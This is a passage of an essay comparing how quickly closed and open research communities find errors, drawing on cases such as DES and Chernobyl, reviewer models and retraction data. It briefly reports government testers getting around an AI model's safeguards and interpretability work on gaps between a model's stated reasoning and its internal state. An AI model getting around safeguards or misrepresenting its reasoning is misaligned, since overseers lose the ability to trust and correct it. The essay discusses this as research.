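# Do closed research communities find errors faster or slower than open science?

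## What is a closed research community, and what counts as finding an error?

A closed research community is a group of researchers who let only approved people see their methods and results. A state's classification system, trade secret law or company policy may impose this restriction. Open science is research published so that any competent stranger can examine, repeat and criticise it. It is not obvious which kind of community corrects its mistakes sooner. A closed group has fewer outside critics, but it may also have better data and stronger reasons to get things right.

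Two cases show the difficulty. IBM engineers designing a cipher in 1974 already knew of differential cryptanalysis, an attack that compares how pairs of related messages come out of the cipher, but open researchers did not publish it until about 1990. Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, gives this account in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. Soviet reactor designers knew by 1983 that the emergency shutdown of their RBMK reactors could in some conditions briefly raise the power instead of cutting it. The flaw was still there in April 1986, when an RBMK at Chernobyl blew up, and it probably contributed decisively to the accident, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers.

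Both groups did their research in secret. One was about sixteen years ahead of open researchers, while the other left a known and dangerous fault in place. These cases conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about making a discovery and the second is about fixing a fault.

### Degrees of closure

A single project can be open in one respect and closed in another. The US government published IBM's cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in full. But after talks with the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, IBM kept its reasons for the design secret. Outsiders could run the cipher and attack it, but they couldn't check the designers' reasoning.

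Fully published work lies at the open end of the scale. With delayed publication, authors write up a result but hold it back for a time. According to a reviewer in Inference, researchers at the University of California discovered plutonium in December 1940, and a group under Glenn Seaborg sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, but the details weren't published until after the war. TIME reported on the "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications in those years, and said the *Physical Review* had so little new, nonsecret work to print that it came out once a month instead of twice. Delayed work can eventually reach the same audience, but outsiders have no chance to spot its mistakes while it is held back.

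A trade secret has no planned release date. In *Removing Knowledge*, the historian Peter Galison (2004) describes how Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, compared trade secrets point by point with the state's technical secrets. Both must actually be secret, give their holder an advantage, and be shared only with people inside the organisation who need to know them. Quist's main example was the recipe for Coca-Cola, which reputedly only two executives know. But outsiders are better placed to catch errors in a product like Coca-Cola, which anyone can buy and analyse, than in a warhead, which very few of them can test.

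American officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage they expect from disclosure, but people with the right clearance may still discuss it with one another. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes a classified community of this kind at the US national laboratories, with secret conferences, publications and interlocking committees. In 2013 the American intelligence agencies founded a secret, peer-reviewed journal of cybersecurity research, according to *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*, a post by the Federation of American Scientists. In a budget document, the agencies described the journal as the first of its kind and conceded that researchers doing non-public work in the field had previously had no widely recognised secure place to publish.

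At the closed end, an organisation gives each cleared person only the information their task requires, a practice security officers call compartmentalization. An engineer with a high clearance may never see the calculation on which their own depends. The practice affects even the people who run the system. Galison reports that officials who classify documents in different domains cannot communicate with one another, and that each isolated branch has formed its own routines for hiding information.

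The order is rough, because a company's recipe can have fewer readers than a Top Secret report. Catching mistakes depends on how many competent people can see enough of the work to notice them.

That number need not be low, because a closed community can be large. Galison estimated in 2004 that the classified world in the United States was five to ten times larger than the open literature that reaches libraries, and he compared four million holders of security clearances with 500,000 college professors. In 2019, 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information, and 1.3 million of them had a Top Secret clearance, according to an official count reported in ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022).

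These figures cover all secrecy, and secret research is only a part of it. Clearance holders include soldiers, clerks and guards. Much of the classified paperwork also repeats existing secrets. In 2001 American officials made 260,678 original decisions to classify something and almost 33 million derivative ones, or about 126 for each original. In a derivative decision, a new document inherits the marking of an older secret that it draws on. Still, if only one clearance holder in a hundred did research, they would form a community of about 42,000 people, larger than many open disciplines.

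### From suspicion to repair

In this comparison, an error is a claim, method or design that does not do what its makers believe it does. Finding one means identifying a fault that others can check, so suspicion alone does not count. For example, because IBM gave no reasons for the design of DES, many outsiders suspected that it contained a trap door, a hidden weakness that those who knew of it could exploit. Coppersmith, who openly acknowledges that he is an interested witness, denies this and writes that IBM was hiding a strength. Whether or not he is right, the outsiders had not found an error, because they had not identified a fault that others could check.

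Someone has found an error when they can state what is wrong and show others why. Seeing a symptom is not enough. In hindsight, an event at the Leningrad nuclear plant in 1975 pointed to a dangerous weakness in the RBMK reactor, but the IAEA's advisers saw no sign that anybody had analysed the event thoroughly.

Even then the error is still in place. Its removal has four stages:

- Detection: at least one person identifies the fault.
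- Reporting: that person tells others who rely on the work or could repair it.
- Acceptance: the people responsible agree that the fault is real and that it matters.
- Correction: they change the work, and the change reaches everyone who uses it.

The Soviet designers completed the first two stages but not the third. Start-up tests at two plants showed the shutdown effect in November and December 1983. The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and said design changes would follow. But according to the IAEA's advisers, there was apparently a widespread view that the conditions in which the effect would be important would never occur, and he made no such changes before the accident.

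A community can be fast at one stage and slow at another because each stage depends on different people. Detection depends on how many capable people look and what tests they have. To report an error, the finder needs someone to tell and some assurance that doing so will not end their career. Acceptance often depends on the people who made the mistake, and correction takes money and authority. A secret laboratory might therefore spot a fault within a week but deny it for years, although a director who admitted it could order the repair the next day. In open science, an outsider can announce a mistake without permission but cannot make the author or the journal withdraw the paper.

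Fixes can also fail, so a claim to have corrected an error needs to be checked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that after British government testers found a way around an OpenAI model's safeguards, the company said it had dealt with the problem, but the testers could not properly verify the final version.

### Error latency and lead time

Error latency is the time from when an error is made to a given stage in removing it. Suppose researchers make an error at time t₀, detect it at t₁, report it at t₂, accept that it is an error at t₃ and correct it at t₄. The latency to detection is t₁ − t₀, and the latency to correction is t₄ − t₀. The difference, t₄ − t₁, is how long the error remained after someone detected it.

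The dates are rarely clear-cut. For the RBMK, t₀ falls some time after a 1965 draft design in which the absorbing rods still covered the whole height of the core. If detection came in late 1983, it took at most about eighteen years, and the fault then remained known but uncorrected for almost two and a half years until the accident. But a Soviet commission whose findings the IAEA reprinted also lists a February 1977 proposal by the chief design engineer for offsetting the same effect. If that counts as detection, the second interval grows to nine years.

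Lead time is the number of years by which a closed group made a discovery before open researchers published the same thing. For differential cryptanalysis, it is about sixteen years. A long lead time is weak evidence of how quickly a group finds errors, partly because it depends on how long the group kept the discovery secret. If IBM had published the attack in 1974, the lead would have been zero, but its engineers would have been just as able. The comparison is also uneven, because closed researchers can read the open journals while open researchers cannot read closed work. When a closed group comes second, it learns the result from the journals and nobody records the lag.

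Discovering something new is a different task from finding a mistake in one's own work. A new attack on ciphers need not embarrass anyone in the community, but a mistake may embarrass the person who made it, perhaps someone senior, and sometimes a budget rests on the mistaken claim. People can therefore be slow to report or accept an error even when it was easy to detect. People trying to make a discovery also know to look for one, whereas nobody has a reason to look for an error that nobody suspects. Galison notes that secret American satellites monitoring for Soviet nuclear tests first detected gamma-ray bursts, now a main object of study in astrophysics. That discovery doesn't show how soon the satellite teams would have found a fault in their own instruments.

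A closed community's head start on a discovery can still shorten how long it takes to find errors when the discovery is itself a tool for finding faults. IBM's team used its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis to choose the lookup tables inside DES, closing off a weakness before the cipher went into use. Coppersmith estimated that, as a result, an attacker using that technique would need the target machine to encrypt more than 10¹⁵ bytes of text of the attacker's choosing.

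### Alignment research and what sealing it would mean

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human goals, values and intentions. Researchers train a model to behave in a certain way and test whether it does. Some also practise interpretability, which means examining a model's internal workings rather than its behaviour. Google DeepMind uses it to look for gaps between the reasoning a model gives and its internal state, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A typical error would be a safety test that an unsafe model passes. Such errors are hard to rule out because, as Singh points out in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that no serious one remains.

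Sealed alignment research would keep its methods, data and results inside one organisation or project. Some alignment research is already kept internal. *On Closed Door AI Safety Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the leading AI companies keep part of their safety research internal, based on multiple accounts, some from current and former employees. It also cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, which is delayed publication as defined above. The evidence is anecdotal, and the post says most of the unpublished work is held back for mundane reasons, such as the time it takes to write up a small improvement. Some methods could also help competitors build more capable systems or help attackers get round safeguards.

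The models may also become harder to reach. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which relays reporting by Axios. Outside researchers who cannot see a company's safety methods can still test many of its products. If a model were kept internal, they could not test it either.

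## Why do sociologists of science expect secrecy to protect errors?

The argument that research needs outside critics is much older than AI. The American sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, set out four norms that he thought scientists feel obliged to follow:

- Universalism: scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it.
- Communism, meaning common ownership: a discovery belongs to the whole community, and its author keeps only the recognition.
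- Disinterestedness: whatever their private motives, scientists answer to their peers for what they claim.
- Organized skepticism: scientists suspend judgement and examine every claim by evidence and logic, including claims that other institutions hold sacred.

Merton called secrecy the "antithesis" of common ownership. He was partly describing scientists' morals, but he also made a causal claim. He believed that fraud was almost absent from science because results can be verified and fellow experts scrutinise them, and he saw no good evidence that scientists were more honest than other people. Where qualified peers no longer provide this check, he expected experts to abuse their authority and pseudo-sciences to appear.

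Merton was writing about fraud, but his reasoning also applies to honest mistakes. Experts can check a result only if they are allowed to see it, and they need a reason to check it. In science that reason is usually recognition, which Merton noted depends on publication. He tied recognition to original discoveries, so critics earn it only if their colleagues count a refutation as a contribution. Secrecy leaves fewer people able to check the work and prevents them from earning public recognition for doing so.

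All this is a theory of why science corrects itself, and Merton didn't test it. He inferred the norms from what scientists wrote and what made them indignant, and he gave no figures for fraud.

### Quist's list of harms

Arvin Quist, the Oak Ridge classification officer who compared trade secrets with state secrets, described how the same problems arise in practice. His chapter *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, updated in 2002, is partly a guide for people who classify documents at the US Department of Energy. He thought errors caused by inadequate peer review might be among the most expensive consequences of classifying research.

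A classified report reaches only a few readers. Perhaps none of them has the expertise to review it properly, and any who do may have a stake in the answer. According to a 1972 *Harvard Law Review* article that Quist quotes, the only experts on a complex new weapon are often people with a vested interest in it, so Congress has nobody else to ask.

Compartmentalization further shrinks the group of possible critics. In unclassified laboratories, a colleague known as a "technological gatekeeper" often picks up outside news and passes it on. Quist reports that information in classified fields travels mostly in written reports, with no apparent gatekeeper. He suggests that need-to-know rules may be the reason, since they can stop scientists from discussing a problem even with colleagues who have the same clearance. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime atomic bomb project, conceded part of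 this point in 1946, when he told a Senate committee that scientists do better work the more they know about related fields, but that military security mattered more in atomic research.

Quist also thought that able scientists may avoid secret work because they can't publish it, and that those who take it on may let their standards slip when no first-rate outsider reviews the results. He cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who told Congress in 1946 that there is always "a certain inbreeding of ideas" within one country. The members of a closed group might therefore tend to miss the same errors for the same reason.

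These claims have uneven support. Secrecy reduces the number of reviewers almost by definition. The claim about missing gatekeepers rests on how laboratories communicate, not on how many mistakes they make. On recruitment, Quist cites official complaints from 1949 and 1970 and reports another from 1966, but he gives no hiring figures. He also mentions contrary testimony from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who claimed in the 1950s that the best scientists would leave the weapons laboratories if they could no longer test weapons. If Strauss was right, some very good scientists wanted to do secret work.

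The only evidence for the decline in standards is testimony. Quist quotes a research manager at a weapons laboratory who said that unclassified fields made far more progress than classified ones. The historian Matthew Connelly repeats the same remark in *How US Intelligence Agencies Hid Their Most Shameful Experiments*, so the two sources provide only one witness. Connelly also quotes the physicist Robert McCrory, whose laboratory worked with the weapons laboratories. McCrory said that some of the classified work was so poor that it would be "laughed off the face of the Earth" if released, but Connelly admits that we can only guess which work he had in mind.

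Nobody in this group counted the errors in comparable samples of classified and open reports. Quist says only that the classified ones "may" contain more.

Quist gives two historical cases. In the first, the British navy chose a gun-control system for its warships in secret in 1912 and 1913. Following the historian William McNeill, Quist says that secrecy was a major reason the navy picked the inferior system, and that the choice badly hurt it at the Battle of Jutland. This is one historian's reading of a decision that surely had several causes.

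The other case is clearer. During the Second World War, German physicists mismeasured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, so they stopped seriously considering it as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in a reactor. American physicists measured carbon accurately, built their first reactors with graphite, a form of carbon, and kept their figures out of the journals. The Germans never learned the correct value during the war. Withholding a result can evidently let an error persist, but in this case the error persisted in a rival group, while the American group, which was just as secret, had the correct value.

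### The Pentagon's own critics

The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon on technology, heard many of the same complaints and largely agreed with them. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired its Task Force on Secrecy, whose members included Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb. The task force concluded that the Pentagon could usefully cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent, and that classifying technical information could easily do more harm than good by "stifling critical discussion and review".

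The task force came closest to discussing hidden errors when it considered weaknesses in weapons already in service. It thought secrecy about major weaknesses was essential, especially until they were fixed. But it warned that officials must make sure this secrecy did not stop people from recognising or fixing problems.

The defence scientists' criticism is more credible because they had little obvious reason to criticise their own field. However, scientists also like to be free to publish, and the report gives their judgement rather than the results of a study. For example, they said the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew greatly after the government decided in 1946 to release wartime research. That example concerns progress rather than the correction of mistakes, and much else changed when the war ended.

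The task force recommended leaving research and early development open as a general rule and protecting detailed designs and manufacturing techniques. Some members thought the country would gain in the long run from complete openness, but they agreed this was impractical.

Connelly describes a case that is closer to a controlled comparison. In the early 1950s the British and American governments each sponsored research into whether dogs could find buried mines. The British chose Solly Zuckerman, an anatomist, who designed his experiment so that handlers could not unconsciously guide the dogs. He found no solid evidence that dogs could find mines reliably. The US Army hired J. B. Rhine, a parapsychologist who hoped to prove that extrasensory perception was real, and Rhine convinced himself that the dogs had special powers.

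Connelly uses the contrast to illustrate the poor quality of secret research. But both governments were doing military research, so secrecy alone can't explain why only one of them got a sound study. Army officials themselves found, in follow-up work, that Rhine's results were random. The correction was incomplete, since Rhine used the army's money to start new research and the Office of Naval Research then funded a decade of work on extrasensory perception in pigeons.

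### Secrecy inside open science

Merton's argument would also be weaker if open scientists did not behave as he described. Ian Mitroff, then at the University of Pittsburgh, spent three and a half years following 42 prominent scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks. In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), he argued that each of Merton's norms has a counter-norm that justifies the opposite behaviour.

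One of these counter-norms is secrecy. In *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists*, Bray and von Storch (2014) call it "solitariness" and define it as keeping findings secret at least until publication. Mitroff regarded the counter-norms as more than lapses. He thought science seemed to need the conflict between them and the norms to be rational at all.

His interviews help to explain why. In *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, an account of the same project, he describes asking the scientists which colleagues were most committed to their pet theories, and three names came up repeatedly. The group rated these three as extremely or markedly creative, and saw virtually no change in their positions over three years, even as new data came back from the moon. One scientist said that you don't consciously falsify evidence, but you give less priority to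 data that go against you. Mitroff concluded that scientists try to confirm their own theories, and that if they try to refute any, it is their opponents'.

This counts against disinterestedness as a description of scientists, but it makes access to their work more important. If people are poor judges of their own theories, somebody else has to test them. A motivated rival will test them more energetically than a neutral colleague, but needs to see the work first.

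Scientists who want credit for a result must eventually publish it, and then their rivals can attack it, so secrecy before publication only delays criticism. In Bray and von Storch's survey of 286 climate scientists, most respondents disapproved of hiding information that might be important to others, but they disagreed widely about whether scientists could keep initial findings secret to make sure of the credit. Only about 7 percent of the people contacted gave usable replies, so the sample may not be typical. Bray and von Storch also cite a British survey by Bruce Macfarlane and Ming Cheng in which 21 percent of natural scientists said they were secretive about work in progress. State secrecy has no comparable deadline, because researchers doing classified work don't have to publish to get paid or promoted.

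Lunar science was also an unusual example of open science. According to the NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, the agency worried about theft of the samples and an unseemly scramble to publish. Its contracts required strict security for the rocks and restricted the first presentation of results. Few people could handle the evidence, which may explain some of the behaviour Mitroff recorded.

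### The classified community

Secret laboratories have copied many of the institutions of open science. The scientists and managers whom Westwick studied at the US national laboratories accepted secrecy for pragmatic and patriotic reasons, and they fitted it into a working scientific community. Colleagues can question a speaker at a secret conference, and scientists can earn a reputation among cleared readers through secret publications. People who sit on more than one committee can carry criticism from one laboratory to another. Staff at competing laboratories also have a motive to look for each other's mistakes.

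Such a community could meet both of Merton's conditions, access and reward, on a smaller scale. It is much harder to judge how well it meets them, because we can't infer from a journal's existence how many mistakes its readers caught, and need-to-know rules still apply. Some secret fields also waited a long time for these institutions, as cybersecurity did for its secret journal.

### Who needs to see the work?

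In Merton's account, the people who keep scientists honest are "fellow experts" and "qualified compeers", so his mechanism does not strictly require publication to the world. He thought the general public often could not tell a genuine scientific claim from a spurious one. Publication matters because it puts the work in front of the experts, and a closed organisation could try to do the same by inviting them in.

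The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, came close to this. Quist acknowledges that the project classified most of its information and heavily compartmentalized it, yet produced excellent results. He explains that it employed most of the top nuclear physicists and chemists of the United States, Britain and Canada, along with recent émigrés from Europe, so information could flow among the people best able to use it. Few secret projects can recruit most of the world's experts in their field.

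A project that can't publish its work has to choose its critics, so its managers must guess in advance who might notice a fault they have missed. Publication lets anyone competent volunteer, including people whose salaries do not depend on the programme. A cleared reviewer, an outsider who gets access to secret work to judge it and promises not to disclose it, may be just as independent. But this reviewer can't publish an objection, so the sponsor has to provide some other reason to examine the work carefully and criticise it frankly.

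The defensible version of Merton's argument is therefore that a community needs enough critics to find its errors. Those critics need independence and access to the research, and they must gain something by speaking up, or at least lose nothing. Open publication is the simplest way to meet these conditions, but a closed community could meet them too.

Even then, criticism may not lead to correction. In 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency began a programme to find out whether extrasensory perception existed and had military uses. As Connelly recounts, the army commissioned a review from the National Research Council in 1985, and the panel found no scientific justification for believing in such powers. The army ran between fifty and a hundred more experiments over the next decade. A second outside review, in 1995, again found no clear evidence of the paranormal, and added that nobody had used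 the results to guide an intelligence operation in about twenty-five years of experiments.

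## Can a small closed group find errors as fast as a large open one?

Merton argued that science needs critics, but he did not work out how many. Suppose n people review a piece of work independently, and each has the same chance p of noticing a particular error. One reviewer misses it with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each reader has a probability p = 0.10 of finding the error. A closed group of twenty reviewers then misses it with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Now suppose the group publishes the work, and 500 outsiders are competent to check it. If 2 percent of them do, those ten readers miss the error 35 percent of the time. If 5 percent do, those 25 readers miss it 7 percent of the time. The outsiders are more likely than the closed group to find the error only if more than twenty of them, or 4 percent, check the work.

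These figures are only illustrative, and insiders may well be better reviewers than outsiders because they can see the raw data and question the people who did the work. If that doubles each insider's chance of noticing the error to 0.20, all twenty will miss it only about 1 percent of the time. Matching them would take 43 outside readers, almost 9 percent of the 500. A small group can be very good at catching errors if its members are skilled and review the work independently.

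### When reviewers share a blind spot

Colleagues who trained together, use the same software and believe the same theory are unlikely to be independent. The inbreeding of ideas that von Neumann described can make them all tend to miss the same kind of error.

Suppose the twenty insiders share a blind spot that hides 20 percent of errors, and each has the usual 10 percent chance of noticing any other error. They would miss all of the hidden errors and 12 percent of the rest, which raises their overall miss rate from 12 percent to about 30 percent. Twelve outside readers without the blind spot would now find more errors than the insiders, so the open group would overtake the closed one when 2.4 percent of the 500 read the work, instead of 4 percent. Forty insiders with the same blind spot would still miss 21 percent of errors, and no number of them could get below 20 percent.

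The blind spot matters more as time passes. Suppose every reviewer looks again each month, with a fresh 10 percent chance of noticing any error they are able to see:

| Reviewers | Errors missed after one month | Errors missed after two months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 insiders, no blind spot | 12% | 1.5% |
| 20 insiders, blind to one error in five | 30% | 21% |
| 10 outside readers | 35% | 12% |
| 25 outside readers | 7% | 0.5% |

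After one month the insiders with the blind spot are slightly ahead of ten outside readers, but after two months they are well behind. A closed group can therefore find most errors faster and still miss some indefinitely. Assuming a fresh chance each month is generous, since someone who has overlooked a mistake once will probably overlook it again.

Outside readers can share a blind spot too. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that researchers usually set out to confirm a finding because they are already close to the people who made it, which makes their confirmations less independent. Five hundred readers from one school of thought could therefore count as far fewer than 500 in the model.

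Shared tools might have a similar effect. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated research teams, some advised by an AI system, looking for a good combination of methods. Recommending the same best practice to every team helped only if the problem split easily into separate parts and the teams used the advice in moderation. Otherwise the teams settled too early on similar methods and did worse in the long run. Advice tailored to each team worked better across a wider range of problems. The simulation concerns the search for good methods, so it is only indirect evidence about finding errors.

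### Estimating how many errors remain

A group can use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many errors it has missed. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have applied the method to faults since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

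Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a report, another finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests she finds about half of all errors. Her 15 should then be about half the total, so the report contains roughly 30. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 15 ÷ 10. Together the reviewers have found 25 different errors, so about five remain.

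The estimate depends on the reviewers being independent, and it is usually too low when they are not. Both reviewers will tend to find the glaring mistakes. If this raised the overlap from 10 to 12, the estimate would fall to 25 errors. The reviewers would have found 23 of them, so only two would seem to remain, even if the true total was still 30. Errors that neither reviewer can see are a worse problem, because adding ten of them to the report would change neither the reviewers' lists nor the estimate. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers divide the report between them, because their lists will then have little overlap.

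In practice, underestimation seems to be the usual problem. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that estimates of remaining faults come out too low because software development doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions. They proposed a correction based on experience, which improved the estimates. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) tested several versions of the method on real inspection data and found that none was accurate enough with too few inspectors, and that the underestimate could be substantial. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors.

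*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) uses a newer technique to give a cautious estimate of how likely a user is to encounter a fault that nobody has found yet. In simulations, the estimate was at least as high as the true figure at every sample size. With samples of 25 user encounters, for example, the estimate averaged 29.3 percent and the true figure was 27.7 percent. The simulations used artificial populations with known faults because real bug reports don't record how many users encountered each fault.

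A closed laboratory could use capture–recapture without publishing anything, by giving the same report to two teams and comparing the errors they find. If both teams are insiders with the same blind spots, their lists may overlap heavily and make the report look more reliable than it is. A cleared reviewer with a different background would make the comparison more informative. If that reviewer's list barely overlapped with the insiders', many errors would probably remain.

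### Anderson's case that openness makes no difference

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that open and closed software are equally secure under ideal conditions. He was responding to a debate in which supporters of open source code said that many readers would find its faults, and opponents replied that attackers could read it too.

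Anderson started from models of reliability growth, which describe how software fails less often as testers find and remove bugs. Testers tend to first find the bugs that cause frequent failures, so progress slows. After t hours of testing, the remaining bugs cause failures at a rate of about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code.

Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. An hour of testing then achieves only 1/λ as much, so the testers leave more bugs behind, and anyone who could read the code would find failures λ times as often. But attackers cannot read the code either, which slows their search by the same factor. The two effects cancel, so an attacker still finds failures at a rate of K/t. With or without the source code, 10,000 hours of testing should produce a system that withstands about 10,000 hours of attack.

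This result is about security and does not mean that open and closed systems remove errors equally fast. Anderson notes that testers without the source code will have removed fewer bugs. The closed system is as secure as the open one only because secrecy also hampers attackers. Secrecy offers no such protection against accidents, since the operators at Chernobyl did not have to discover the shutdown flaw to trigger it. For such errors, secrecy makes the flaw harder to find and has no offsetting benefit.

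Unlike Anderson's testers, members of a closed research group can see the whole design. He considered a similar arrangement, in which dozens of employees test a product with the source code and tens of thousands of outsiders then test it without the code. He thought the outsiders' combined effort would soon outweigh the employees', even if each outsider's job were a hundred times harder. Outsiders could test DES this way, but they could not test a warhead.

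In a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson spelled out his assumptions. There must be enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs must be independent and similarly distributed, testers must find them at random, and somebody must fix each one as soon as it is found. He expected most real systems to break at least some of these conditions, and gave examples:

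- Bugs can be related. Few people outside the payment industry looked at the processors that protect cash-machine PINs for most of their first twenty years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.
- Testers differ in motive and skill. Evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than rivals or ambitious research students. Software that one person has tested until it seems very reliable may quickly show new bugs to a second tester.
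- Vendors delay repairs. IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them, and another vendor spent a nine-month grace period arguing over which department was to blame.

Most of these examples favour openness, but Anderson also saw a case for closed systems. A component's security depends on how closely people actually examine it, and volunteers find testing boring. He doubted that they would examine the smartcard drivers in Linux, an open-source operating system, as closely as an enemy government might. The 2 percent of readers in the simple model illustrate the same point.

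Anderson's evidence on the overall balance was thin. Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, but Windows had perhaps ten to twenty times as many users. In his model, that should have made Windows more reliable by the same factor. He inferred that better code or more effective testing was helping Linux match Windows despite having fewer users. But reported vulnerabilities include only those that someone found and disclosed. He thought a better test would be to follow a program that had split into an open and a closed version.

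### Can less communication make a community more reliable?

More independent reviewers have always been better so far, but reviewers who share their results may stop being independent. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to argue that scientists can do better as a group when they know less about each other's results.

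He illustrates the problem with four medical researchers comparing an established treatment with a new one. The new treatment is better, but only two researchers believe this and test it. By bad luck, both get results that count slightly against it. When all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence in the new treatment falls from 66 percent to 46 percent. Everyone returns to the old treatment, and because using it produces no evidence about the new one, nobody discovers the mistake. If the optimist had seen only her own result, her confidence would have fallen only to 56 percent and she would have run another trial.

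Zollman then simulated communities of up to about ten researchers. In some, everyone saw everyone else's results, while in others the researchers formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results. The rings were more likely to settle on the better treatment, because a run of bad luck with it reached only two neighbours and somebody usually kept testing it. They also took much longer to settle, because good results spread slowly too.

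Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations under a wider range of conditions and found the benefit in only a small part of that range. Zollman had given the treatments success rates of 50 and 50.1 percent, which are very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent.

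Larger communities also had little to gain from restricting communication. Even with Zollman's original success rates, 100 researchers who shared everything reached the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs, compared with 100 percent for a ring, and they took an average of 20 rounds rather than the ring's 1,977. Restricting communication helped noticeably only when the community was small, the treatments were nearly equal and each round produced little data, and otherwise it just slowed learning.

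Zollman now accepts that the difficulty of the problem is critical. In his review *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), he cites the reply by Rosenstock and colleagues and writes that a diversity of approaches helps little when a problem is easy. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which limiting what people could learn from each other sometimes improved the group's performance, so the effect does not appear only in simulations.

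Closed groups are often small and may work on hard problems, which are the conditions in which Zollman's effect appears. But closing a group to outsiders does not separate its members from each other. Twenty colleagues who attend the same weekly meeting resemble Zollman's fully connected community, and one unlucky experiment could put them all off a good idea. Compartmentalization does separate them, but it may also stop good results from ever reaching the people who need them, whereas in Zollman's ring networks those results eventually spread.

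What the separated teams tell each other also matters. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated two groups choosing between the correct theory that burning things take up oxygen and the rival theory that they release a substance called phlogiston. One group observed the gas absorbed during burning, and the other observed the change in mass, which was stronger evidence for oxygen. When the groups shared only what each theory predicted, the group observing the gas continued to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. The better-informed group happened to be right in this simulation, but the same exchange can go wrong when the evidence behind it is misleading, as Zollman's four researchers show.

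## How fast does open science find its own errors?

Researchers can't easily count how many outsiders check a published paper, but they can measure how long a retraction takes. Journals date both the paper and any retraction notice, which formally tells readers not to rely on the paper. The time between the two dates is the latency to correction.

### From publication to retraction

*Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) measured the time from publication to retraction for 2,047 retracted articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The average was 33 months, with a range from less than a month to about 25 years. Fraudulent papers took longest to be retracted, at 47 months on average, compared with about 26 months for papers with scientific errors or plagiarism.

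A few very late retractions pull the average up. *Slaying the Undead* (Joëts and Mignon, 2025) found almost the same mean, 34 months, among 25,480 retracted articles from many disciplines, but a median of only 21 months. Journals retracted a quarter of the articles within about nine months, but the slowest quarter took almost four years or longer, and one article took 81 years. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) searched 107 million works published between 1992 and 2021 and found about 31,000 retracted ones. The median time to retraction in the last decade of its data was about two years.

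It is hard to tell whether journals are getting faster at retracting articles. In the PubMed sample, retraction took an average of 50 months for articles published by 2002 and 24 months for later ones. But the sample dates from May 2012, so it could include an article from 2010 only if the journal had retracted it within about two years. Steen and colleagues acknowledged that slower retractions of recent articles were still to come. When they sorted the same articles by year of retraction, the average rose slightly, from 30 months before 2003 to 34 months afterwards. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found no significant change in that field, with medians of 21 months in 2000–2009, 16 in 2010–2019 and 17 in 2020–2023.

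The most encouraging figure has the same problem. Retracted COVID-19 papers lasted only eight months on average before retraction, according to *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research* (2024). Many people were reading those papers closely, but none had been out long enough to be retracted after a decade.

### Delays after someone raises a problem

Much of the delay seems to come after somebody has publicly questioned the paper. On the website PubPeer, anyone can comment on published research, often under a pseudonym. Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references by EIC* reports PubPeer's count of 20,784 papers that had comments before they were retracted. The median time from the first comment to the retraction was ten months. Some first comments raise only a suspicion, so this is a rough measure of how long a known error survives.

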